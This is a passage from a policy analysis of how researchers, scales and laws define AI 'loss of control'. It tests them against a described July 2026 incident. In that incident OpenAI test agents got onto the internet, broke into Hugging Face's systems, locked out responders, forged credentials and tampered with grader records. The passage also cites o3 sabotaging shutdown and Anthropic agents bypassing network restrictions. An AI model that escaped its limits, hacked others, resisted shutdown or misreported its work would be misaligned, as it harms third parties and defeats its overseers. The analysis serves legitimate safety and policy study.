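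This is mostly right about the Toronto program. A model small enough to fit on one chip has modest abilities, and 5,800 copies of it are not equivalent to one much more capable model. METR's 2024 decision to give replication a low priority as a separate test supports this view. Under the 2026 Safety Report's wording, the survivors would still count as a loss of control if removing the last of them were extremely costly, but few people would put them in the same category as an AI that can resist a government.

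But the comparison with worms holds only if the surviving program stays as weak as it began. Unlike an old worm, an AI-driven program can change its approach when the old one fails, so repairing the flaw it used last month may not stop it. It might also change its model. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* lists swapping one model for another among the ways a capable system could make itself cheaper to run, and the same step could make it more capable. Developers keep publishing better small models that anyone can download, so a program that survived on neglected machines for two years could end up running a far better model without anyone having improved the program.

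## Degrees of lost control and the point of no return

A definition with a single threshold either groups a weak program running on neglected machines with an AI that can resist a government, or excludes one of them. Some authors therefore use a scale instead, so that officials can ask how much control people have lost and how hard it would be to regain.

### Apollo Research's three degrees

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research distinguish three degrees of lost control. A Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as an event can be, and their main example is human extinction.

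The researchers derived the degrees from a review of 130 works by academics, think tanks and government agencies. They looked for scenarios, meaning passages that explain in some causal detail how an AI could bring about a particular outcome. Most of the works never use the phrase "loss of control", so the researchers compared each scenario with four existing definitions, among them the EU's and the Safety Report's, and kept it if at least one could reasonably cover it. That left 40 scenarios, of which only 12 described their outcome concretely enough for anyone to estimate what it would cost.

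Four of the 12 scenarios end in extinction, two involve failures of critical infrastructure, and two involve engineered pandemics. The other four are a large war, a cyber incident, an economic disruption and a case of mass manipulation. Stix and colleagues found existing estimates of what such an event would cost for about half of the scenarios and made rough calculations for the rest.

The price is a proxy for both severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which means stopping the AI from doing more and halting whatever it has already set off. Interrupting the harm doesn't require undoing it, just as someone can stop a row of dominoes in mid-fall without standing the fallen ones up again.

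The estimates run from $30 billion to $550 trillion, the figure for extinction. To fit them on one graph, the researchers convert dollars into a score:

score = 100 × log10(dollars) / log10(5.5 × 10^14)

Extinction, valued at $550 trillion (5.5 × 10^14 dollars), scores 100, and a loss of one dollar scores 0. The base-10 logarithm of 5.5 × 10^14 is about 14.74, so each tenfold increase in cost adds 100/14.74, or roughly 6.8 points. The logarithm of 30 billion is 10.48, so an event costing $30 billion scores 100 × 10.48/14.74, or 71.

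The line between a Deviation and Bounded loss of control is at $1.4 billion, which scores 62. This threshold comes from a 2011 assessment in which the US Department of Homeland Security and other agencies decided how costly an event had to be to matter nationally. They set the figure at $1 billion for a cyberattack on data, and Stix and colleagues adjusted it for inflation.

Because the scale is logarithmic, a score of 62 corresponds to $1.4 billion, about one 390,000th of the $550 trillion for extinction, even though 62 looks like most of the way there. This does no harm on a graph, but it could badly mislead a minister who saw only the scores.

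The choice of threshold also matters. For floods, earthquakes and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, the same American assessment used a threshold of $100 million, which would score about 55 after a similar adjustment. If an AI attacked a power grid and did $500 million of damage, the attack would count as a national event under the original assessment but as a Deviation on Apollo's scale.

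All 12 scenarios score above 62. Stix and colleagues infer that writers reserve "loss of control" for events worse than any so far. They exclude Deviations from the term, including the deleted database and a case in which OpenAI's agent Operator bought something for a user who had only asked it to find the cheapest option.

The inference is weak because the twelve scenarios are better evidence of what their authors fear than of where control ends. People who write about the future of AI describe the disasters that worry them, and few would bother to set out step by step how an agent might lose a company's files. Stix and colleagues also acknowledge that extinction is unusually easy to price, which may explain why it makes up a third of the sample.

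### One number on two axes

The graph has severity on one axis and persistence on the other, but each scenario has the same score on both. The literature rarely contained enough detail to estimate persistence separately, so Stix and colleagues used one estimate for both. All 12 points therefore lie on a diagonal line, and the second axis adds no information. In a note, they accept that severity and persistence need not be equal, but they consider them close enough for these scenarios.

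The hardest cases to classify are those in which the damage is large but easy to contain, or small but hard to contain. Suppose an agent brings down a country's payment system, at a cost of $5 billion, and its operator switches it off an hour later. By cost this is Bounded loss of control, but by ease of containment it is a Deviation. A harmless program that nobody can delete would rank low by cost and high by difficulty of containment. Neither case fits Apollo's degrees, which are defined as though damage and difficulty rise together.

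Persistence also covers harm that outlasts the AI. If an agent helped someone release a virus and its operator shut the agent down the same day, the pandemic could still last for years, with the AI stored on a disk and fully under control. The scenario would score very high. That is a fair way to measure a disaster, but people would have lost control of the virus rather than the AI.

Stix and colleagues define the top degree, Strict loss of control, in two ways. Sometimes it means extinction, and sometimes it means "existential catastrophe", the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, with extinction only as an example. The difference would matter if an AI permanently ruled over living people. Under the narrower definition this would not be Strict, and it would not be Bounded either, because nobody could ever end it.

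Putting a monetary value on human disempowerment makes its severity even harder to measure. If the AI ran the economy well, output might rise, and the formula would have no loss to convert. Humanity could be prosperous but permanently under the AI's control, and the formula could rate that as less severe than a bad hurricane. Stix and colleagues left human disempowerment out of their study because it was too uncertain for their method. That was reasonable, but their scale therefore cannot rank one of the outcomes people fear most.

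The scale is most useful to emergency planners, who already compare floods and epidemics by cost. The July break-in at Hugging Face would presumably be a Deviation on this scale, since OpenAI stopped its agents within days of noticing them and the damage described so far looks far smaller than $1.4 billion.

### Five warning levels

The Institute for Security and Technology built its scale to warn of an event before it happens. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) starts from the institute's definition, under which only the operator has to have lost control. In one version, the paper adds the condition that the operator can no longer return the system to an earlier safe state.

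The paper's method comes from the Cold War, when intelligence agencies listed what an enemy would probably do before attacking, then watched for those signs. An indicator is a behaviour that would be worrying if it occurred, and an indication is a documented case of it. The paper lists seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, taking resources without permission, pursuing a wrong goal that happened to work in training, and gradually drifting away from intended behaviour. One indication of self-preservation comes from Palisade Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. In its first trials, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs so that it could keep working.

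| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indications anywhere |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that found the same indicator |
| 3 | Consistent patterns across different deployments, or two indicators together |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, deliberate concealment, measurable harm, or systems that undermine safety mechanisms |
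| 5 | Control mechanisms have broken down, corrections do not work, and harm is spreading at scale |

One author told IST that the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse what is happening. The scheme also has a threshold past which only "destructive measures" can make systems safe again.

The July incident has features of both Level 3 and Level 4 on the institute's scale. OpenAI's agents took over an internal service, shut the company's responders out of it and stole keys, which fits the description of Level 4. But OpenAI regained control of its machines by ordinary means, which suggests Level 3 if the test is whether people can reverse the situation. Either level is fairly near the top of the institute's scale, while on Apollo's scale the incident does not count as loss of control at all. The two scales can both be right because they serve different purposes.

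One weakness of the levels is that they depend on what people have noticed. A company that improves its monitoring will find more incidents and may push the level up while making everyone safer. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also warn that by Level 4 the systems may already be widely used, and that AI may act too fast for people to intervene. When they published the paper in February 2026, they took no position on what the level was.

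### What counts as a way back

Both scales use the difficulty of recovery as a sign of severity, but "no path back" can mean several things. Nobody may be able to stop the AI, however much they were willing to sacrifice. Stopping it may be possible, but only by doing more damage than the AI would. Or there may be a remedy with tolerable drawbacks, but the people with the authority to use it cannot agree on it.

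Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for RAND, considers three ways a government could respond to a dangerous AI that had spread around the world: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which would damage electronics over a wide area, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools to fight the rogue system. Vermeer chose measures that one country could in principle carry out alone and at short notice. If one of them worked, the loss of control would literally be reversible. But a pulse that disabled the AI's computers could also disable hospital equipment, and people who had to do that to their own cities would have regained control only in a very limited sense.

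A more sensible test is whether taking the path leaves people better off than leaving the AI alone. Let C be the cost of removing the AI, H the harm it would do if it turned out to be dangerous, and p the probability that it is. Removing it is worthwhile if

p × H > C

This assumes that the removal works and that people can weigh the AI's harm and the disruption of removing it on the same scale, which is doubtful when the harm is extinction. But it explains why the same step can count as a way back in one case and not in another. Switching off the internet for a month would be absurd if it only removed a harmless program, but reasonable if it prevented human extinction. Permanence alone is therefore a poor measure of danger, because a harmless program might stay for good while a far more dangerous AI remained worth removing.

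A shutdown that is clearly worthwhile for the country might still ruin the company hosting the AI, which is a reason to decide in advance who can order a shutdown and who compensates whom.

### Knowing in time

Suppose that removing a spreading AI would cost $1 billion today and that the cost doubles every week. If the AI is dangerous and left alone, it will do $1 trillion of harm. Officials who see a 1% chance that it is dangerous should act at once, because the expected harm is $10 billion. If they instead wait nine weeks, until they are 50% sure, removal will cost $512 billion and the expected harm will be $500 billion. Removing the AI will then no longer be worth the cost, even though they will have much better evidence.

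The figures are invented, but officials will face the same problem whenever costs grow faster than confidence. Acting early is also difficult because, at a 1% chance, 99 alarms out of 100 would be false. Responding to all 100 would cost $100 billion and prevent $1 trillion of harm, but a government would struggle to persuade voters that the spending was worthwhile after dozens of false alarms.

In this example the chance to act passes in the ninth week, even if the AI does nothing visibly harmful until the following year. Kokotajlo argues in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that the date that matters is this point of no return, when people who want to reduce the risk can no longer reduce it much. It could come years before anything that looks like a takeover.

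That date is not the same for everyone. A researcher who could have changed how a model was trained may lose the chance when the company releases it, while a government can still act for years. Influence can also fade gradually, in which case any single date is a simplification. Stix and colleagues call loss of control a "creeping problem" because it may be difficult to say when it happens, especially in advance.

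Stix and colleagues suggest looking for an earlier condition, which they call a state of vulnerability. A society is in this state when its AI systems have, or could get for themselves, enough access, permissions and ability that a single trigger would lead to loss of control. The trigger might be a misaligned goal or an ordinary malfunction, so even completely solving the alignment problem would not remove the danger. Stix and colleagues expect society to reach this state eventually unless it manages the pressure to use AI for more important work.

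This is more practical than searching for the point of no return, because people can check for much of it in advance. An electricity company can find out which of its controls an agent can operate, which passwords the agent has, and whether the agent needs them, even without knowing the agent's goals.

Exercises help with a different part of the problem. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four RAND sessions in which participants played senior US security officials and had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Such an attack is at least obvious, and it is harder to rehearse a situation in which nothing has happened for a month and nobody knows whether the last clean-up worked.

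### AI takeover and existential catastrophe

At the worst end of these scales are AI takeover and existential catastrophe, either of which can happen without the other. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, uses "AI takeover" to mean AI systems actively seizing power and disempowering humanity in the process. Bales quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risks, which include extinction and other events that "permanently and drastically destroy" the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life for desirable development.

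A takeover would not be an existential catastrophe if people regained power after ten years. Even a permanent takeover might not be one, because Bostrom's definition refers to intelligent life that began on Earth, which could include AI. Someone who thought the AI had built a flourishing civilisation could consistently deny that its permanent takeover was an existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe can also happen without a takeover, for instance through a pandemic engineered by people.

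Bales focuses mainly on the assumption, left undefended in many arguments about takeover, that if AI gained enormous power, people would lose theirs. "Power" can mean power over someone, which is the ability to make them do what they otherwise would not, or power to do things, a general capacity that one party can gain without anyone else losing it. For example, a scientist who cures cancer becomes rich and influential, and the patients can do more as well.

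So people do not lose power simply because AI gains some. Bales describes three ways in which they might:

- Domination means that AI systems have illegitimate power over people, for example by forcing them to work. Bales concentrates on cases in which the systems actually use that power.
- Incapacitation means that people lose the capacity to make a good life for themselves, perhaps because AI systems have taken the land and energy they need.
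- Disenfranchisement means that humanity no longer has a say in how civilisation develops.

These can occur separately. In one of Bales's examples, people keep most of the Earth's resources and live well, while AI systems take over the rest of the galaxy and build a civilisation there. Nobody forces these people to do anything, but they have no influence over most of what happens from then on. Bales leaves it somewhat open whether this counts as disempowerment.

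Whether a powerful AI would radically disempower people depends on its goals and how strong it is. A system with a small, short-term goal has little reason to control a civilisation, while one whose goal is to keep getting more of something might take everything. An AI would have most reason to dominate people if it were strong enough to do so but still needed their work or could be threatened by their resistance. Bales calls this range of strength the Goldilocks zone and is not sure it exists. Even inside it, trade might serve the AI's goals better than force, as it often does between countries. Bales concludes that the case for expecting radical disempowerment is fairly strong given the assumptions of those most worried about it, but that the arguments for those assumptions are speculative.

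### Losing control without a free AI

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose their influence without any AI seizing it. The paper argues that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well both because people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people. Companies need workers, who then have wages to spend, and governments need taxpayers. Even a dictator needs guards, who might refuse an order. In the United States, about 60% of national output goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output.

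If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, companies and governments need people less and are under less pressure to keep them satisfied. Each step towards this has an ordinary motive. A company that insists on human managers loses business to competitors that don't. A government that lives off taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, as in some oil states today. It might pay everyone an income to replace lost wages, but people would then depend on a government that no longer needed their work or taxes.

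Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have less and less control over the law or what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get food, energy or basic freedoms because AI systems can put the same resources to more profitable use. The process could become practically irreversible, since people would have lost the wages, strikes and votes they might have used to reverse it. This could happen even if every AI followed its instructions correctly.

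An AI being free and humans losing control can therefore each happen without the other. In the table, "free" roughly means that nobody directs the AI and no owner can stop it, and people are in control if they can still steer their own societies.

| | People steer their societies | People no longer steer their societies |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is not free | A company's coding agent, which its operator can stop | Gradual disempowerment, in which every AI has an owner and does its assigned work |
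| The AI is free | A weak self-spreading program that nobody manages to wipe out | AI takeover |

The AIs in gradual disempowerment are not free, even though society depends on them too much to switch them off. Each owner could stop its own AI at any time and would only lose customers to a competitor. Nobody could stop all the AIs together, because people fail to coordinate.

Bales's galaxy falls between the two lower cells because the people in it control their own planet and nothing else. The column headings also don't specify which people are in control. If a small group used obedient AI to seize a country, the AI would not be free and the group would be in control, but everyone else would belong in the right-hand column.

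### Whether the slow version should share the name

There is a good case for not calling gradual disempowerment "loss of control". The process involves no incident, no particular system to shut down and no moment at which to raise an alarm. Kulveit and colleagues propose remedies such as taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of important decisions and tracking AI's share of the economy, which are of little use to an emergency planner. The 2026 Safety Report's chapter covers only AI that actively undermines control, so an official who had read it could easily be confused to hear "loss of control" used for job losses.

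The shared name has already caused some confusion. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses "gradual loss of control" for small disruptions that weaken society until a critical event sets off a catastrophe, but its worked example is gradual disempowerment through job loss, which doesn't require such an event.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises a separate objection that the slow version is unlikely to happen at all. Jedlička argues that accounts like Kulveit and colleagues' include only the feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out that people notice what is happening to them, organise and fight back. People also act on what they expect, as when depositors ruin a sound bank because they believe it will fail. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could by itself cause a social upheaval, or "social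 singularity", before the AI arrives.

Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance but argue that those who hold out against AI will lose to those who adopt it, and that companies will use their growing wealth to influence the governments that might restrain them. Jedlička is probably right that this underrates politics, and irreversibility is the part of the argument with the least evidence. But people resist by striking, voting and protesting, and the process would make these less effective. Resistance therefore has a much better chance early on, and a slow loss of control also has a point of no return, though nobody could put a date on it.

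The best reason to keep the two problems under one name is that the slow one makes the sudden one worse. The more a country relies on AI to run its hospitals, ports and payments, the more disruptive it is to switch AI off in an emergency, which raises C in the formula above. A rogue system that a country could have removed with little disruption in one decade might be too disruptive to remove in the next, even if it has become no more capable.

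Tkeshelashvili and colleagues distinguish "losing control of AI", when a system gets past the measures meant to restrain it, from "losing control to AI", when people hand over their decisions or can no longer resist what they do not understand. Their example is the Soviet Union, whose citizens gave up property and free speech to the party. The system those citizens had helped create then developed in ways that even its leaders did not fully control.

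## How laws and company rules set the threshold

Nobody has to act on Apollo's degrees or the Institute for Security and Technology's warning levels. But once an event fits a legal definition, a company may have to report it within days or switch a model off, and may face a fine if it doesn't. The July incident is a good test of such definitions because its main facts are public, it harmed another company, and it injured nobody. The lack of injuries matters a great deal to whether the incident fits them.

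Shortly after OpenAI's disclosure, Booth reported that California and New York require AI companies to disclose an incident only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property. The laws are broader than Booth's summary, which omits the one clause that might have covered OpenAI.

### California: death, injury or deception

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. An analysis for the California State Assembly calls it "much narrower than its predecessor", a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The law applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer that discovers a "critical safety incident" must report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death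 or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

The enacted text, which the legal archive AGORA reproduces in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or exfiltrates them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm.
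- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour, and must show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Booth's figures come from the definition of catastrophic risk, which covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The incident must result from a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The separate clause on loss of control requires only one injured person.

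In July, OpenAI's agents carried out a cyberattack that no human was overseeing, and they arguably evaded OpenAI's control. But the known damage is far below $1 billion and nobody was hurt, so only the deception clause could apply.

It is less clear whether the clause on deceiving the developer applied. The agents shut OpenAI's staff out of an internal service and used a stolen signing key to forge credentials and regain administrator access. This deceived a computer, but it is unclear whether that counts as deceiving the developer. Some agents also tampered with records of their own work, but they did so to fool the automatic grader, and OpenAI found little evidence that they meant to mislead its staff. The exemption for evaluations might not help OpenAI, because ExploitGym was designed to bring out hacking, not deception of the company running the test. It would also have been awkward for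 OpenAI to deny an increased risk after writing that its models' abilities could allow for real loss of control. California law probably did not require OpenAI to report the incident, but the state could have argued that it did.

The law never defines "loss of control", which could matter in a less dramatic case. Suppose a hospital's coding agent deletes patient records that an engineer told it to leave alone, and a patient dies because a doctor cannot see an allergy note. Under the EU's wording, people arguably could not reliably direct the agent, so its developer would have to report a critical safety incident. Under the Safety Report's wording, the death was an ordinary software accident, because anyone could have switched the agent off and control was therefore never lost. Every year, starting by January 2027, the state will review the law's definitions of which models and developers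 it binds, but not its definition of an incident.

### New York's two versions

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating an amendment to replace most of its content. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry.

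*New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), AGORA's copy of the legislature's version, gave large developers 72 hours to disclose a "safety incident". The term covered any known case of "critical harm", which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage. The harm had to result from a weapon of mass destruction or from certain crimes that a model commits on its own. The term also covered lesser events if they provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm": a model acting autonomously other than at a user's request, the theft or escape of its weights, its unauthorised use, and the critical failure of technical or administrative controls.

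Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill in the state assembly, wrote in July that this version would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident. According to Booth, Bores added that the final version "allows companies to hide events like this".

Bores is probably right about the earlier version. OpenAI's technical controls had failed badly, and its agents had gone well beyond what anyone had requested. That version's definition of critical harm includes damage from a model that acts without meaningful human intervention in ways that would be criminal for a person. The agents had just done such things to a real company, on a smaller scale. It is hard to think of better evidence short of the critical harm itself, though OpenAI could have argued that a test without the usual safeguards is poor evidence about the risk from its products.

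The amendment repealed that text. As introduced in the New York State Senate (2026), the amendment copies California's four kinds of incident almost word for word but keeps the 72-hour deadline. The 72 hours start when a developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Bores's complaint about the final version is therefore fair unless the deception clause applies.

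The earlier version would also have taken effect sooner, 90 days after becoming law, or around 19 March 2026. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note from the law firm Wiley, Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March, and the amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. In July, OpenAI therefore had no duty under the Act to report anything to New York.

### Europe: a separate list of serious incidents

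The EU Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, bases its reporting duty on a separate list of serious incidents rather than on its definition of loss of control. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights. A model exfiltrating itself counts as a cybersecurity breach, whether or not it injures anyone.

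The July incident fits that category best. The agents broke into both OpenAI's systems and another company's, so it makes little difference whose security the rule is meant to protect. OpenAI connected its models to the intrusion on 20 July and would have had until 25 July to report it. It could object that the duties apply only to models on the European market, and that the research model, which did most of the hacking, was never released there. That objection is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, the released model that took part in the same test.

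The Code shows that a law can require a report of an event like July's without anyone first deciding whether it was a loss of control. It is much easier for a company to determine within five days whether the agents broke into a computer system.

### Three bills in Congress

A U.S. Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, S. 2938, has the broadest definition. Its "loss-of-control scenarios" include an AI that departs from the rules its designers or operators have set. The July incident easily qualifies, as does the agent that deleted a database, and so would a chatbot that gives a discount against company policy. The bill would require developers of advanced AI to take part in an evaluation programme under the Secretary of Energy. A broad definition makes sense for a programme looking for early signs of trouble, though it would be absurd as a trigger for an emergency.

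The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) has more immediate consequences. It would require the largest AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop their models, and to report a "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. After such an incident the department could order a company to restrict a model or shut it down, with fines of up to $20 million a day for disobeying. Four things count as covered incidents:

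- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut down
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
- a model hiding its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to the July incident. But Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* points out that the exclusion would apparently cover an identical event, because OpenAI was running a test. The bill's draft text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI made the incident public, which may explain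 the mismatch.

The exclusion sensibly protects researchers who deliberately put models in situations where they might resist shutdown. A law that treated every such experiment as an incident would discourage this work. However, it is hard to decide when a test ends. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which Hugging Face's live servers were not. But it leaves "other structured testing" undefined, and the agents were still working on OpenAI's exam when they broke in, so the exclusion could still apply. California's narrower exemption covers only evaluations designed to elicit the behaviour in question. Congress could also limit the exclusion to conduct that stays inside the test environment.

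Even without the exclusion, OpenAI could argue that its agents had pursued the goal it gave them, a high score, by means it had not intended. That argument might fail, because the bill's examples of an unintended goal include subverting a monitoring mechanism and changing safety restrictions without permission. But it would turn a decision about an emergency shutdown into a dispute about the model's goal, which is the hardest of the facts to establish.

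The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) follows California's list of critical safety incidents but omits the words about death and bodily injury. Any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights would count, as would "loss of control of such model", whether or not anyone was hurt. The developer would have 72 hours to report an incident once it knew enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred.

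Removing the few words that require injury brings the bill much closer to covering what happened in July. Whether an event is covered would then depend almost entirely on the phrase "loss of control", which the bill does not define. The developer would be the first to interpret it, within three days, and would have an interest in reading it narrowly. OpenAI described "real loss of control" as something its models' abilities could allow, which suggests that it might not have considered the July events reportable.

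Congress could solve most of this by defining the phrase in terms of facts that a company can check. For example, control might count as lost when agents act outside their developer's limits and the developer either doesn't know or has tried and failed to stop them. What happened in July would qualify on both grounds, but a sandbox escape that staff noticed and ended at once would not.

Both House bills date from 23 July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives record lists the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) as introduced that day. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists that bill, H.R. 9925, as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

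### OpenAI's own "Critical" level

Developers also set their own thresholds, usually based on what a model can do, regardless of what it has done so far. OpenAI publishes its thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of such a model until it had specified safeguards and security standards fit for that level.

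Nolan (2026) writes in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* that a model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out an entirely new attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

Several critics told Nolan that the July models appeared to have reached this level. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought they had on "a plain reading", because the agents had worked alone for a weekend and chained together several unknown flaws. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, took a similar view of the unreleased model. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, which lobbies for AI legislation, said that if what happened in July did not cross the threshold, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold works.

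Johnson also identified the best counter-argument, which is that "all severity levels" might require a more serious kind of flaw than the agents used, such as one that gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system. The words "many" and "hardened" raise similar problems, because the agents broke into only one outside company's core systems, and anyone can argue after a successful break-in that the target was not well defended. The alternative route to Critical requires only one target, so the critics' case is stronger there, but it still depends on whether the attack was new and the target well defended.

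OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 "High", the level below Critical. It did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models met the Critical standard, and promised a technical report instead. It went partway towards a halt by locking away the research model's weights and pausing some of its training.

Critics had already disputed OpenAI's use of the High level. In February, they accused the company of skipping the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its policy required for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only when a model combined high hacking ability with the ability to work alone for long periods, which it said this model had not shown. Johnson argued that the July model clearly had both.

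If a model is rated Critical, OpenAI has promised to halt development only until it has specified suitable safeguards, so the rating requires stronger protection but does not permanently rule out further development.

A rating of this kind also measures a model's capability rather than whether its operator can control it. A model rated Critical could do exactly as its operator wishes, and a much weaker one could ignore every instruction. A capability threshold is useful because a company can apply it before anything goes wrong, but in July the break-in was part of the evidence that the company might have applied its threshold too late.

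California's SB 53 makes it harder for companies to drop commitments like the Preparedness Framework, which Nolan calls voluntary. The law requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it, and forbids materially false statements about their compliance. If the framework includes a promise to halt development, breaking that promise could be illegal. But the company still sets the threshold, and may change it if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

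| Rule | Status in July 2026 | Does it cover the July incident? | Words that decide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Probably not | "death or bodily injury"; possibly "deceptive techniques" |
| RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it | Replaced | Probably | "critical failure" of controls, with "demonstrable evidence" of increased risk |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Signed, not yet in effect | Probably not | The same as in California |
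| EU Code of Practice | In use; voluntary | Probably, at least for the released model | A serious cybersecurity breach |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Proposed | Yes | Departing from the operator's rules |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed | Probably not | "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Depends on the definition | "Loss of control", which it does not define |
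| OpenAI's Critical level | Company policy | Disputed | "all severity levels"; "many hardened" systems |

### The case for a low threshold

Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a think tank on AI and the law, told Booth that the two states had set the reporting threshold so high that "only the most grievous incidents will actually be reported". A report made after such an incident can help people deal with the damage but gives little warning.

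OpenAI had a lot to report before the break-in, including the agents' first unwanted internet access on 26 May and the alert of 27 June. If the June episode had counted as reportable and OpenAI had faced a 72-hour deadline, officials would have known by 30 June, eight days before the agents got back onto the internet and eleven days before they entered Hugging Face's systems. Under California's 15-day deadline, the report would have been due on 12 July, in the middle of the attack.

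A legal duty to report could have helped inside OpenAI. The leaders responsible for detection did not understand what the agents' messages meant, and someone preparing a statement for the government would have had a strong reason to find out. Officials themselves might have done nothing with a June report, since OpenAI's own on-call staff saw no need to stop the run.

Near misses also reveal faults that other companies may share. All four of Anthropic's break-ins happened in tests built by one outside firm, so any other developer using that firm's tests had good reason to check its own. Anthropic chose to publish its findings, but mandatory reporting would make such warnings depend less on a company's willingness to disclose embarrassing information.

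### The case for a high threshold

A threshold that is too low could make the important reports hard to find among the minor ones. At the rates Anthropic reported for early versions of Claude Mythos Preview, ten million training episodes would produce 5,000 attempts to bypass network restrictions and 1,000 successes.

Suppose four of the 1,000 successes were early signs of something serious, and an agency had the staff to investigate 50. If it chose them at random, it would have about a 19% chance of examining at least one of the four (1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.19). The agency would need a good way to sort the reports much more than it would need additional ones. Frequent false alarms could also lead officials to ignore the phrase "loss of control" when it mattered, as Stix and colleagues fear.

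A low threshold can also penalise companies for monitoring their agents closely. They will discover more incidents than careless companies, and will look worse if people judge safety by the number of reports. Bores was glad that OpenAI had disclosed the July incident, but called the incident a "crime" in the same message. Lawyers at other companies could reasonably conclude that they should interpret any reporting duty as narrowly as possible.

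Legislators have tried to reduce this problem. California and New York exempt incident reports from their public-records laws and plan to publish only anonymised, aggregated information about them. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the department would consider, when setting fines, whether a company had disclosed its own violation. The FRONTIER Act would keep reports confidential, but state attorneys general could choose to receive them and could also sue developers for breaking the reporting rules. That might improve enforcement but make developers somewhat less candid.

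These are good reasons to handle reports carefully, but they don't justify waiting until someone is hurt. In the July incident, agents spent days inside another company's live systems without their developer knowing. A threshold that excludes such a case leaves out far more than the trivial incidents that could overload an agency.

But a lower threshold alone would not have been enough. The American deadlines start when a developer discovers an incident or has enough evidence to believe one occurred, so a developer that doesn't look for incidents may have nothing to report. OpenAI was not running its usual monitoring programs on the July tests, and Anthropic found its January break-in about seven months later by searching old records. Any reporting rule therefore depends on a duty to keep and check records.

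### Log, report, stop

Older industries use different thresholds for different purposes. American nuclear plants must notify their regulator of the more urgent events within one, four or eight hours, and have 60 days to send written reports on a range of others. Each plant's licence also sets operating limits. If a plant breaches a limit and its operators can't bring it back within that limit in the time allowed, they may have to shut the reactor down, even though no accident has happened. A separate international scale ranks nuclear events to help the public understand how serious they were.

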